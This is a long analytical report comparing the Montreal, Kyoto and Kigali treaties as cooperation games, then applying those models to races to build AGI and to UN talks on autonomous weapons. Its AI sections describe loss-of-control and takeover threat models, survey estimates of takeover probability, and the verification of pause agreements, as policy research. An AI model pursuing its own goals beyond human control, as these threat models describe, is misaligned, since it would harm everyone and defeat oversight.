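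Members instead approved an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The two levels of target would start as one, and negotiators have not yet decided how strict it will be. Companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. An unnamed delegate told Carbon Brief that if the companies choose the projects and expect a profit, small island states will be the last to benefit.

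The shipping talks are a good check on Saudi Arabia's stated reason for opposing the COP texts, which was that they singled out fuels. If that were its only objection, it should have found the shipping framework easier to accept, because the framework limits emissions and lets shipowners choose how to meet the limits. Instead, Saudi Arabia helped lead the opposition. It could reply that it opposes compulsory payments, but that does not explain its position at the COPs, where the disputed wording imposed no payments. It could also reply that the targets would in practice rule out oil, but that would concede that its concern is selling oil.

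Tonga attached a statement to the outline, warning that it was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session". Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said the islands were willing to take their case elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice. The court advised in July 2025 that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. No exporter can veto the court's opinions, but the court cannot enforce them.

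## Why the ozone treaty held and the Kyoto Protocol did not

In 1987, many of the governments that cannot agree to give up fossil fuels agreed to halve their use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Ten years later, largely the same governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, but global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising. If these governments cared about foreigners as much in 1997 as in 1987, a change in concern cannot explain why only the ozone treaty worked. But a constant, low level of concern could help explain Kyoto's failure if only Kyoto needed states to care about others.

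### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Ozone loss causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last for a century or more and do the same damage whichever country releases them, so the problem is much like climate change.

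The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, a group of related chemicals, from 1992. The United States had wanted a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the European Community only a freeze. Developing countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years before they too had to halve it. Later amendments turned the cuts into bans, and the parties have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

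Two provisions gave reluctant countries a reason to join. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Since 1990, a Multilateral Fund paid for by rich countries has covered developing countries' costs of complying. Barrett notes that members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because members already wanted to keep CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty, and the ban would have prevented that.

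### What each treaty was worth to the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States supported the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of what each would cost and benefit the country. He took the ozone figures from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as cited in Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

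| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit if all parties comply | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,352 | −325 |

The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the difference between them is far too large for inflation to matter. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of the ozone treaty a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded its costs.

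On ozone, the United States resembled the exposed country in the deadlock game, which makes cuts even if no other country does, but on Kyoto it resembled the safe country, which loses from an agreement even when every country complies. Sunstein therefore concludes that neither treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. Kyoto's benefits were small partly because developing countries had no targets. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03 degrees by 2100.

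The United States would have benefited from acting alone, but it wanted a treaty because its own cuts would only have delayed the damage. Within some decades, growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals in other countries would have caught up. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 percent by 2100 without any controls, by 49 percent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 percent under the treaty. Other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans, so the United States could pay them a good deal to take part and still benefit.

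Documents from the time suggest that such estimates affected the decision. In May 1987, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a memo from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cited an estimate that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) described the goal as a policy "in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and warned that the costs of doing nothing could be enormous. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio 2003) found that economic arguments played a significant part, but that officials also recognised ethical questions about future generations. The official analysis counted deaths as late as 2165 and used a low discount rate. That is decent evidence that the Reagan administration cared about Americans not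 yet born, but it doesn't show whether the administration cared about foreigners.

The exact numbers are less reliable. A Canadian study put the ozone treaty's net benefit to the world at about $900 billion, a quarter of what the EPA had estimated for the United States alone. The Canadian study stopped at 2060, but the gap still shows how much the estimates depend on the method. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, questioned Sunstein's use of cost-benefit analysis and his account of what motivates governments. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a conference commenter similarly objected that a country's total costs and benefits do not always drive its policy, which fits the distributive conflict explanation.

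### Whether Kyoto tested concern for others

Sunstein raises a better objection to his own argument, which is that a government that cared about everyone equally would have made the same decisions on both treaties as a selfish one. The ozone treaty was good for both the United States and the world, while Kyoto, on the estimates above, was bad for both.

Kyoto would have cost the United States a net $313 billion, while the rest of the world would have gained about $192 billion, more than half of it from selling emission permits. The United States would have had to value foreigners' gains about 1.6 times as much as its own to accept that trade. If officials believed these estimates, they had reason to refuse whether the country's concern weight was 0 (indifference to foreigners) or 1 (valuing their gains as much as its own), so the refusal can't be used to tell which it was.

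Economists disagreed about whether Kyoto was a good deal for the world. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) found that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts where they were cheapest. Suppose that Nordhaus and Boyer had the costs right but underestimated the benefits everywhere by the same factor.

| True benefits, as a multiple of the estimate | Concern weight at which the United States should join |
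|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0 |

If the true benefits are between about 2.3 and 27 times the estimate, as they may well be, the decision depends on how much the United States cares about others. Nordhaus and Boyer suggested a carbon tax starting below $15 a ton, whereas later American governments put the damage at about $50 and then $190 a tonne. Sunstein himself wrote in 2012 that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would "greatly outweigh the costs", as quoted in Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). But the senators who opposed Kyoto in 1997 did not have the later estimates, so it would be unfair to use those estimates to judge how much they cared about foreigners.

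### Did governments care less by 1997?

Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States led the effort to control CFCs and then resisted binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the reverse. Changes in concern for others could explain this only if Americans came to care less in the same decade that the British came to care more.

Differences in cost are a simpler explanation. The British company Imperial Chemical Industries was one of the world's largest CFC producers, and CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so it lost little when it began asking other countries to do the same in 1983. The Europeans had the head start on Kyoto. Britain and Germany each accepted an 8 percent cut from their 1990 emissions. Britain had already achieved a 5 percent cut,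 and Germany's emissions were already 10 percent lower because East German industry had collapsed. The United States would have had to make the largest cuts relative to its projected emissions.

Britain's position on ozone also changed too fast for a general change in values to be the likely cause. By 1990 the European Community wanted to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and Imperial Chemical Industries had seen that it could make money from substitutes. British public opinion had changed as well, although people may have been worried mainly about their own risk of skin cancer.

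American party politics is further evidence that concern did not fall sharply between the two treaties. The Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously under Ronald Reagan, a Republican not known for environmentalism. Kyoto had no public supporters in the Senate even under Bill Clinton, whose vice president, Al Gore, had helped to negotiate it. All this evidence is indirect, since negotiating positions do not measure concern itself, but it makes a large drop unlikely.

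### Kyoto's missing penalties

Kyoto's first targets for developed countries ran only from 2008 to 2012 and on average required emissions about 5 percent below 1990 levels. Russia had to stay at its 1990 level, but its economic collapse had already brought emissions about 30 percent below that. This left it with a large surplus of permits, which another country could buy to meet its own target without anyone reducing emissions.

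The Kyoto Protocol relied on countries to penalize themselves for missing their targets. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next target, so one that would otherwise have accepted a limit of 1,000 tonnes could hold out for 1,130 and lose nothing. It could also miss the next target and carry the penalty forward again. The penalty was not legally binding either, because that would have required an amendment that the parties never adopted.

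Other members could suspend a country's right to trade permits, but that would have hurt some of them too, since suspending a large seller raises the price for buyers and suspending a large buyer lowers it for sellers.

Both treaties allow a member to withdraw on a year's notice after the first few years. But a country leaving the Montreal Protocol would face the trade ban, while one leaving Kyoto faced nothing comparable. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its Kyoto target, and it later left without penalty. Japan and Russia stayed but took no new targets after 2012.

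The countries that retained their Kyoto targets did better than Barrett and Sunstein had expected. All of them formally met their first-round targets, some by buying permits or credits from abroad. This is evidence that states sometimes keep climate promises without being forced to, but the promises were modest and the largest emitters had made none.

### What two cases cannot separate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 differed in almost every way that might explain their different results. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 helps separate the possible explanations because it applied the ozone treaty's methods to a climate problem.

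| | Montreal, 1987 | Kyoto, 1997 | Kigali, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Skin cancer | Climate change | Climate change |
| Limits on developing countries | Yes, after a delay | No | Yes, after a delay |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade ban | None | Trade ban from 2033 |
| Payments to developing countries | Compliance costs, from 1990 | Credits for individual projects | Compliance costs |
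| Substitutes | In development | Expensive for most uses | Available for many uses |
| Industries affected | Few | Nearly all | Few |

Comparing Montreal with Kyoto can rule out an explanation that depends on a difference that did not exist, but it cannot show which of the many real differences mattered most. Sunstein warns that there are "only two data points". The order of events within each case gives more clues.

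China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although it already included the trade ban. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries had agreed to the fund. This suggests the payments mattered, though the ban had also become more threatening by then because more countries had joined.

Technology changed industry's position. In the 1970s an executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, called the theory of ozone loss "purely speculative". In 1986, after making progress on substitutes, DuPont supported an international limit. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that competitors could not move production to countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, CFC makers were also the best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created a market for replacements as it closed the market for CFCs. Few in the CFC industry still stood to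 lose enough to fight the treaty, unlike in the coal industry.

But technology and treaty design are partly linked, and some of what looks like good luck was a result of regulation. American companies looked for substitutes partly because the government had already restricted CFCs, and they had more reason to invest if a treaty would guarantee them customers worldwide. Complying also cost less than expected.

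Many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the ozone treaty required. However, *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, which used data from about 30 countries, estimated that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty. The study found that production tends to rise with income until a country is fairly rich, and then to fall. So rich countries might have cut CFCs without the treaty, but poorer ones would have used much more.

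### The same gas under two treaties

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto covered HFCs from the start, and the Kigali Amendment later added them to the Montreal Protocol. Comparing how the two treaties handled HFCs is closer than comparing ozone and climate as a whole, because the gases are the same.

Under Kyoto, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that eliminating these emissions would have cost less than €100 million, about €4.6 billion less than the credits cost. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant. The ozone fund instead pays countries what it costs them to comply. By 2016, world consumption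 of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The Kigali Amendment requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and must cut them by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group, including India and several Gulf states, starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 85 percent. These separate schedules settled a bargaining problem by giving countries that wanted an easier deal more time but no exemption.

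By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified its Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026), up from 169 a year earlier. China and India ratified in 2021. The US Senate, which never came close to approving Kyoto, approved Kigali by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. Global production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

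So a treaty can attract nearly every country even when most of the benefit of each member's cuts goes to other countries. This kind of harm was therefore not enough on its own to make Kyoto fail. Countries also may not need the threat of an immediate penalty to join, because most joined Kigali more than a decade before its trade ban on HFCs takes effect, though some may have joined in anticipation of the ban. But it is unclear from Kigali alone how much its design contributed compared with better technology, because companies had developed more substitutes for HFCs by 2016 than by 1997.

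The ozone system does not enforce everything well either. Scientists still measure more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. The parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more research. At the same meeting, they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the fund needed $1.23 to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Donors may have been leaving the cost to one another, or they may have doubted that the fund could spend more when it still had unspent money.

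### Rich victims and poor victims

The indifference explanation is most persuasive when one looks at who stood to be hurt. The skin cancers that ozone loss causes mainly threaten light-skinned people, many of whom live in the rich countries that made most of the CFCs. By contrast, Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5 degrees of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its national income and Africa 3.9 percent, but the United States only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent, and that Russia would gain. On this view, the powerful countries cooperated when doing so cost little and protected their own citizens, and stopped when the victims were mostly foreign.

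Sunstein cites an estimate that American laws implicitly value a foreigner's life at one two-hundredth of an American's. At that weight, the $192 billion that other countries would have gained from Kyoto counts for less than $1 billion. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that the rich countries threatened by ozone loss could pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. Most of the likely victims of climate change, such as Tuvalu, cannot make similar payments.

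Barrett argues that saving the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, and that the treaty's design helped make cooperation worthwhile. India had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer than the United States did, but it joined once other countries paid its costs and threatened its trade, so it did not have to care about skin cancer in Australia to take part.

This answer explains how to get indifferent states to cooperate, but it does not show that they care. It also depends on penalties that would be harder to use against fossil fuels. The ozone negotiators planned to ban trade in goods made using CFCs as well as goods containing them, but experts judged the ban on goods made using CFCs impractical and the parties never adopted it. An equivalent ban for carbon would cover almost everything countries trade, since most goods take fossil energy to make.

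## Which game describes an AI race

Climate change does much of its harm to people who did little to cause it, so a coal exporter that cared only about itself could have good reason to keep mining. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill those who caused it. Even a government that did not care about foreigners would want to avoid that, so indifference to others cannot by itself explain why anyone would run the risk. To run it, such a government would also have to doubt the danger, expect a rival to run the risk anyway, or value winning enough to risk its own citizens' lives.

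Other harms from AI are more like climate damage. Criminals in one country can use an AI system to attack another, workers can lose their jobs to automation while shareholders profit, and a country that wins an AI race might dominate the rest. Indifference can explain why a government or company would accept such harms.

Most game models of AI races are about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it. The players are usually two states or companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work people do, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people.

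### The same race at different levels of risk

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a small game to show how much depends on the size of the risk. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one, and so on. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *r* to each player, so if both start, each suffers expected damage of 2*r*.

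A player that starts gains 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is 1/4, both start and both are better off. If *r* is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both still start, and each ends up with −1/2, though each would have had 0 if neither had started. If *r* is 3/2, neither starts. Concern for others matters when *r* is 3/4, because a player would then hold back if it gave the other's losses more than a third of the weight it gives its own.

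The game changes if a second AI system adds no danger to the first, perhaps because all such systems are deadly or none are. With *r* at 3/2, a player then wants to hold back if the other does, but to start if the other starts, because any damage will happen anyway. This is an assurance problem, which Conitzer compares to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but once one does, the other might as well. Conitzer thinks both would end up lighting candles only out of habit, for example if they had always burned small ones safely and the shops now sold only large ones.

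*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar split. In its model, a country that races by neglecting safety is more likely to get AGI first, but the added risk harms both countries. Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 8 more than getting it second, and that racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 1/2 to 3/4. Racing then gains that country 2, before counting the added risk. If the expected harm to each country from that risk is below 2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, they face an assurance problem.

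The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to two writers who think an agreement is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that each side would be too tempted to break a safety treaty, and asked how treaties had gone on climate, which seemed "a dramatically easier problem". Hunter Ash argued that a country that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has won, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

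A state that builds superintelligence alone either wins or, with probability *p*, loses control and everyone is doomed. According to the essay, the value of *p* above which building alone isn't worthwhile depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. This threshold is 50 percent only if the two are equal in size. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

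*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the future is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A country that races alone gets full control if it survives, so its expected payoff is 80 percent of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2.

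The table gives one country's payoffs in these models. In the essay's two cases, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival worth 1, control worth 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Damage of 3/4 from each racer | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
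| Damage of 3/2, no worse if both race | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Assurance |
| Doom nine times as bad, 5% risk | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doom nine times as bad, 20% risk | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Assurance |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about numbers. Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, and they give a prisoner's dilemma only because the risk to a lone racer is fairly low, at 20 percent. If it were above 34 percent, racing alone would be worth less than a joint pause, and the countries would face an assurance problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes that the dangers of a race are extreme and so arrives at an assurance problem, which it calls a "trust dilemma".

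In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find conditions in which a large gap between the countries leads one to pause and the other to race. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the country behind races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Reassuring the country behind would not stop it from racing, since it already expects the leader to pause.

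### If the rival will race anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger need not deter anyone once a race is under way. Suppose a country's rival will deploy AGI if it does not, and the two systems are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Say that chance is 50%, a catastrophe does 20 in damage to each country, deployment costs 1, and the prize for going first is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe. Going first is then worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, while letting the rival go first is worth −10. The difference would still be 4 if the damage were 2,000, because the expected damage is the same whoever goes first.

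Concern for other people also doesn't affect whether a government races, because they are equally likely to die either way.

Concern for other people can even be a reason to race. Suppose a country thinks its own system has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. Going first would prevent a fifth of the expected damage, so the more the country cares about other people, the more reason it has to go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest, but if they sincerely believe it, their racing isn't evidence that they are indifferent.

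Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy, which rules out an agreement from the start. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues model an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to race. The result also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If two are more dangerous, a country that holds back makes everyone, including itself, somewhat safer even when its rival goes ahead.

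### One round or many

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most shared problems get easier to solve over time, but the race to build AGI does not. Countries that overfish or pollute deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, the damage becomes visible, and there is nothing left to gain by overfishing once the fish are gone. The first country to build AGI might win permanently, using the AGI could extend its lead, and its rivals might get no warning.

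The essay is probably too optimistic about climate. Governments have met every year for three decades but have seldom punished one another for emitting too much, and coal is still profitable. The comparison holds better for AI. Abraham and colleagues model a race in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and they find that cooperation is easier to sustain when the chance of it arriving in a given round is low.

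If the free-riding game used for climate is played once a year and cheating takes five years to discover, a yearly chance of AGI above 13 percent would be enough to undermine the agreement, even before counting the prize for winning the race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race not as a single decision but as one in which two companies continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research. A company that pulls ahead gains only until its rival catches up, so restraint can last without a treaty, even between companies that care only about profit. At low risk, only racing is stable. At medium risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable.

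Restraint is harder to sustain in this model if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can then build a longer lead. In an earlier model, from *Racing to the precipice*, teams instead take more risks when they know more about each other. The results probably differ because teams in the earlier model choose their safety level only once, so they can't use openness to react to what their rivals do later.

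Gan's model also allows a response to cheating. A country that races secretly gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time and 1.0 if the rival does, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than keeping the agreement. But chips keep improving during a pause, so a cheating country needs less time to catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months to less than 6 after two years. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

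Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. In laboratory experiments, groups that knew the threshold for disaster usually avoided disaster, while groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds almost always failed. An AI race could end the same way if each small advance brought a definite profit and only a little more risk. Conitzer notes that a decision whether to "press the button" is a simplification, but that states could create a sharp decision by agreeing on a clear red line. They could then tell when someone crossed it, even without knowing whether it was in the right place.

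### How beliefs and concern for others trade off

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models when a state would break an agreement that inspectors verify through special AI chips. The model can be used to compare beliefs with values. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. A state that breaks the agreement first has a 0.8 chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With a catastrophe risk of *p*, racing is worth 2 × 0.8 × (1 − *p*), so a purely selfish state races if *p* is below 0.375.

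Now suppose the state also cares about others. If their survival is worth *V* and the state's concern weight is *w*, it gains another *wV* if they survive. It prefers the agreement if

1 + *wV* > (1 − *p*)(1.6 + *wV*), which means *wV* > (0.6 − 1.6*p*) ÷ *p*.

About 23 people live outside the United States for each person inside it. If survival is worth as much to each of them as the agreement is to each American, *V* is about 23 for the United States. The last column uses this value.

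| Catastrophe risk | *wV* needed to prefer the agreement | Concern weight needed if *V* is 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58.4 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 10.4 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 37.5% or more | 0 | 0 |

A government's beliefs about the danger can matter more than how much it values foreigners. Raising the estimated risk from 10 to 30 percent reduces the concern for foreigners needed to keep the agreement by a factor of eleven. A government with a concern weight of 0.1 would race if it thought the risk was 10 percent but keep the agreement if it thought the risk was 20 percent. At 1 percent, even a government that valued foreigners as much as its own citizens would race.

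Values still matter at risks of 5 to 10 percent, where a government that gives others' survival a weight of 0.5 would keep the agreement and one that gives it a weight of 0.1 would break it. The threshold for a selfish state depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | A selfish state races if the risk is |
|---|---|
| None | Below 37.5% |
| Winning is worth 1.5 | Below 17% |
| Winning is worth 4 | Below 69% |
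| Its chance of winning is 0.5 | It never races |
| Defeat is worth 0.5 | Below 41% |
| The catastrophe harms only others | Any level |

Who would die matters so much because, as the last row shows, no level of risk deters a state that would itself be safe unless it cares about others. The row on winning chances shows how inspections could help, since a rival that discovers cheating quickly can catch up. Aarne and Petrie used a prize of 1.5 and a risk of 10 percent, which make cheating worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 74 percent. They also acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting.

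All this assumes that the rival keeps the agreement. If both states race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, while a state that holds back alone has only a 20 percent chance. As in Tan's model, racing is therefore the better response to a rival that races, unless catastrophe is certain. A high risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which a selfish state holds back only if it trusts its rival to do the same. It must be 90 percent sure that the rival will comply when the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent, and 60 percent sure when the risk is 50 percent.

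### Misreading a refusal

Suppose two governments care equally about others, each with a *wV* of 2.3. One thinks the risk is 30 percent and proposes an agreement, but the other thinks it is 10 percent and refuses. If the first government assumes the second shares its risk estimate, it would conclude that the second has a *wV* below 0.4, about a sixth of the true figure, and might call it indifferent to human survival. It might also suspect that the second was planning to cheat or didn't trust it. The second might suspect that the proposal was a trick to slow it down, especially if it was ahead.

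Governments may also disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be. In the essay's model, this affects how much trust a state needs before it will hold back, but not whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state can't be defeated by a rival that holds back. With a 20 percent risk and doom at −9, a state that puts defeat at −1 will hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will too. A state that thinks defeat is as bad as doom needs at least an 80 percent chance. Its refusal to hold back looks like mistrust, although it may come from a disagreement about what kind of world the rival would create. It may look like indifference to countries outside the race, which could be destroyed in the catastrophe but cannot win.

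An agreement that takes effect only if evidence of danger appears could help to distinguish between these explanations. A government that sincerely thinks the risk is low should expect to give up little by signing, whereas one that would race even at high risk should refuse to sign. Deciding who judges the evidence would be difficult. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax limits on AI, and warns that governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or care about different dangers. Beliefs also depend partly on interests, since anyone who stands to profit from a race has a motive to think it safe.

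### How far apart the estimates are

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median researcher saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, according to Aarne and Petrie. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of such disasters at 10 percent or more. Many researchers therefore fall on each side of the essay's 10 percent threshold. However, the relevant risk in the models is the risk from an unrestrained race, which is probably higher than the overall risk that researchers were asked to estimate. The forecasting group AI Futures Project put the risk from full-speed development at 75 percent in a scenario that Gan uses.

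Company leaders differ less than one might expect, at least in public. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have given probabilities of 10 percent or more for an AI takeover, Altman has called the risk "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the other three soon voiced support. One would expect this from companies that want to slow down but can't do so alone. Critics reply that government limits might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

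Even people who agree that the danger is serious may have different events in mind. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group asked to list conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in computers to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining very different scenarios. Two people who both put the risk at 10 percent may therefore disagree about what an agreement should prevent.

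It is harder to tell what governments believe. China's president, Xi Jinping, has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, and the White House's 2025 action plan stressed American leadership, but these statements don't show how likely either government thinks a catastrophe is. President John F. Kennedy, by contrast, reportedly thought there had been at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. Finke argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive because they held beliefs this strong.

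## The diplomatic record on military and advanced AI

The diplomatic record on AI is much thinner than the record on climate, which includes 31 yearly conferences and decades of emissions figures that anyone can compare with governments' promises. No treaty sets limits on AI, so no government has broken or withdrawn from one. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but the American and Chinese governments have held only a few official talks on advanced AI, and OpenAI proposed shared limits for AI companies only on 30 November 2026. Most of the evidence therefore concerns what governments refused or promises that nobody has yet had to keep.

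### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by Jurist, a legal news service. An example would be a drone that searches an area for tanks and hits the ones it finds. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in only a few conflicts.

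Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so they have the same veto problem as the climate talks. Campaigners complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018) that one country could block what a majority wanted. Fortune (2021) reported calls to move the issue to another forum after the talks failed again that year.

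From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. Many governments soon wanted to go further. The peace organisation WILPF reported that the number of states ready to start negotiating rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks early in 2026. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

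The experts adopted a report in September, after Russia, the United States and some other countries had insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, or traceability, which is the ability to work out afterwards why a weapon attacked a particular target.

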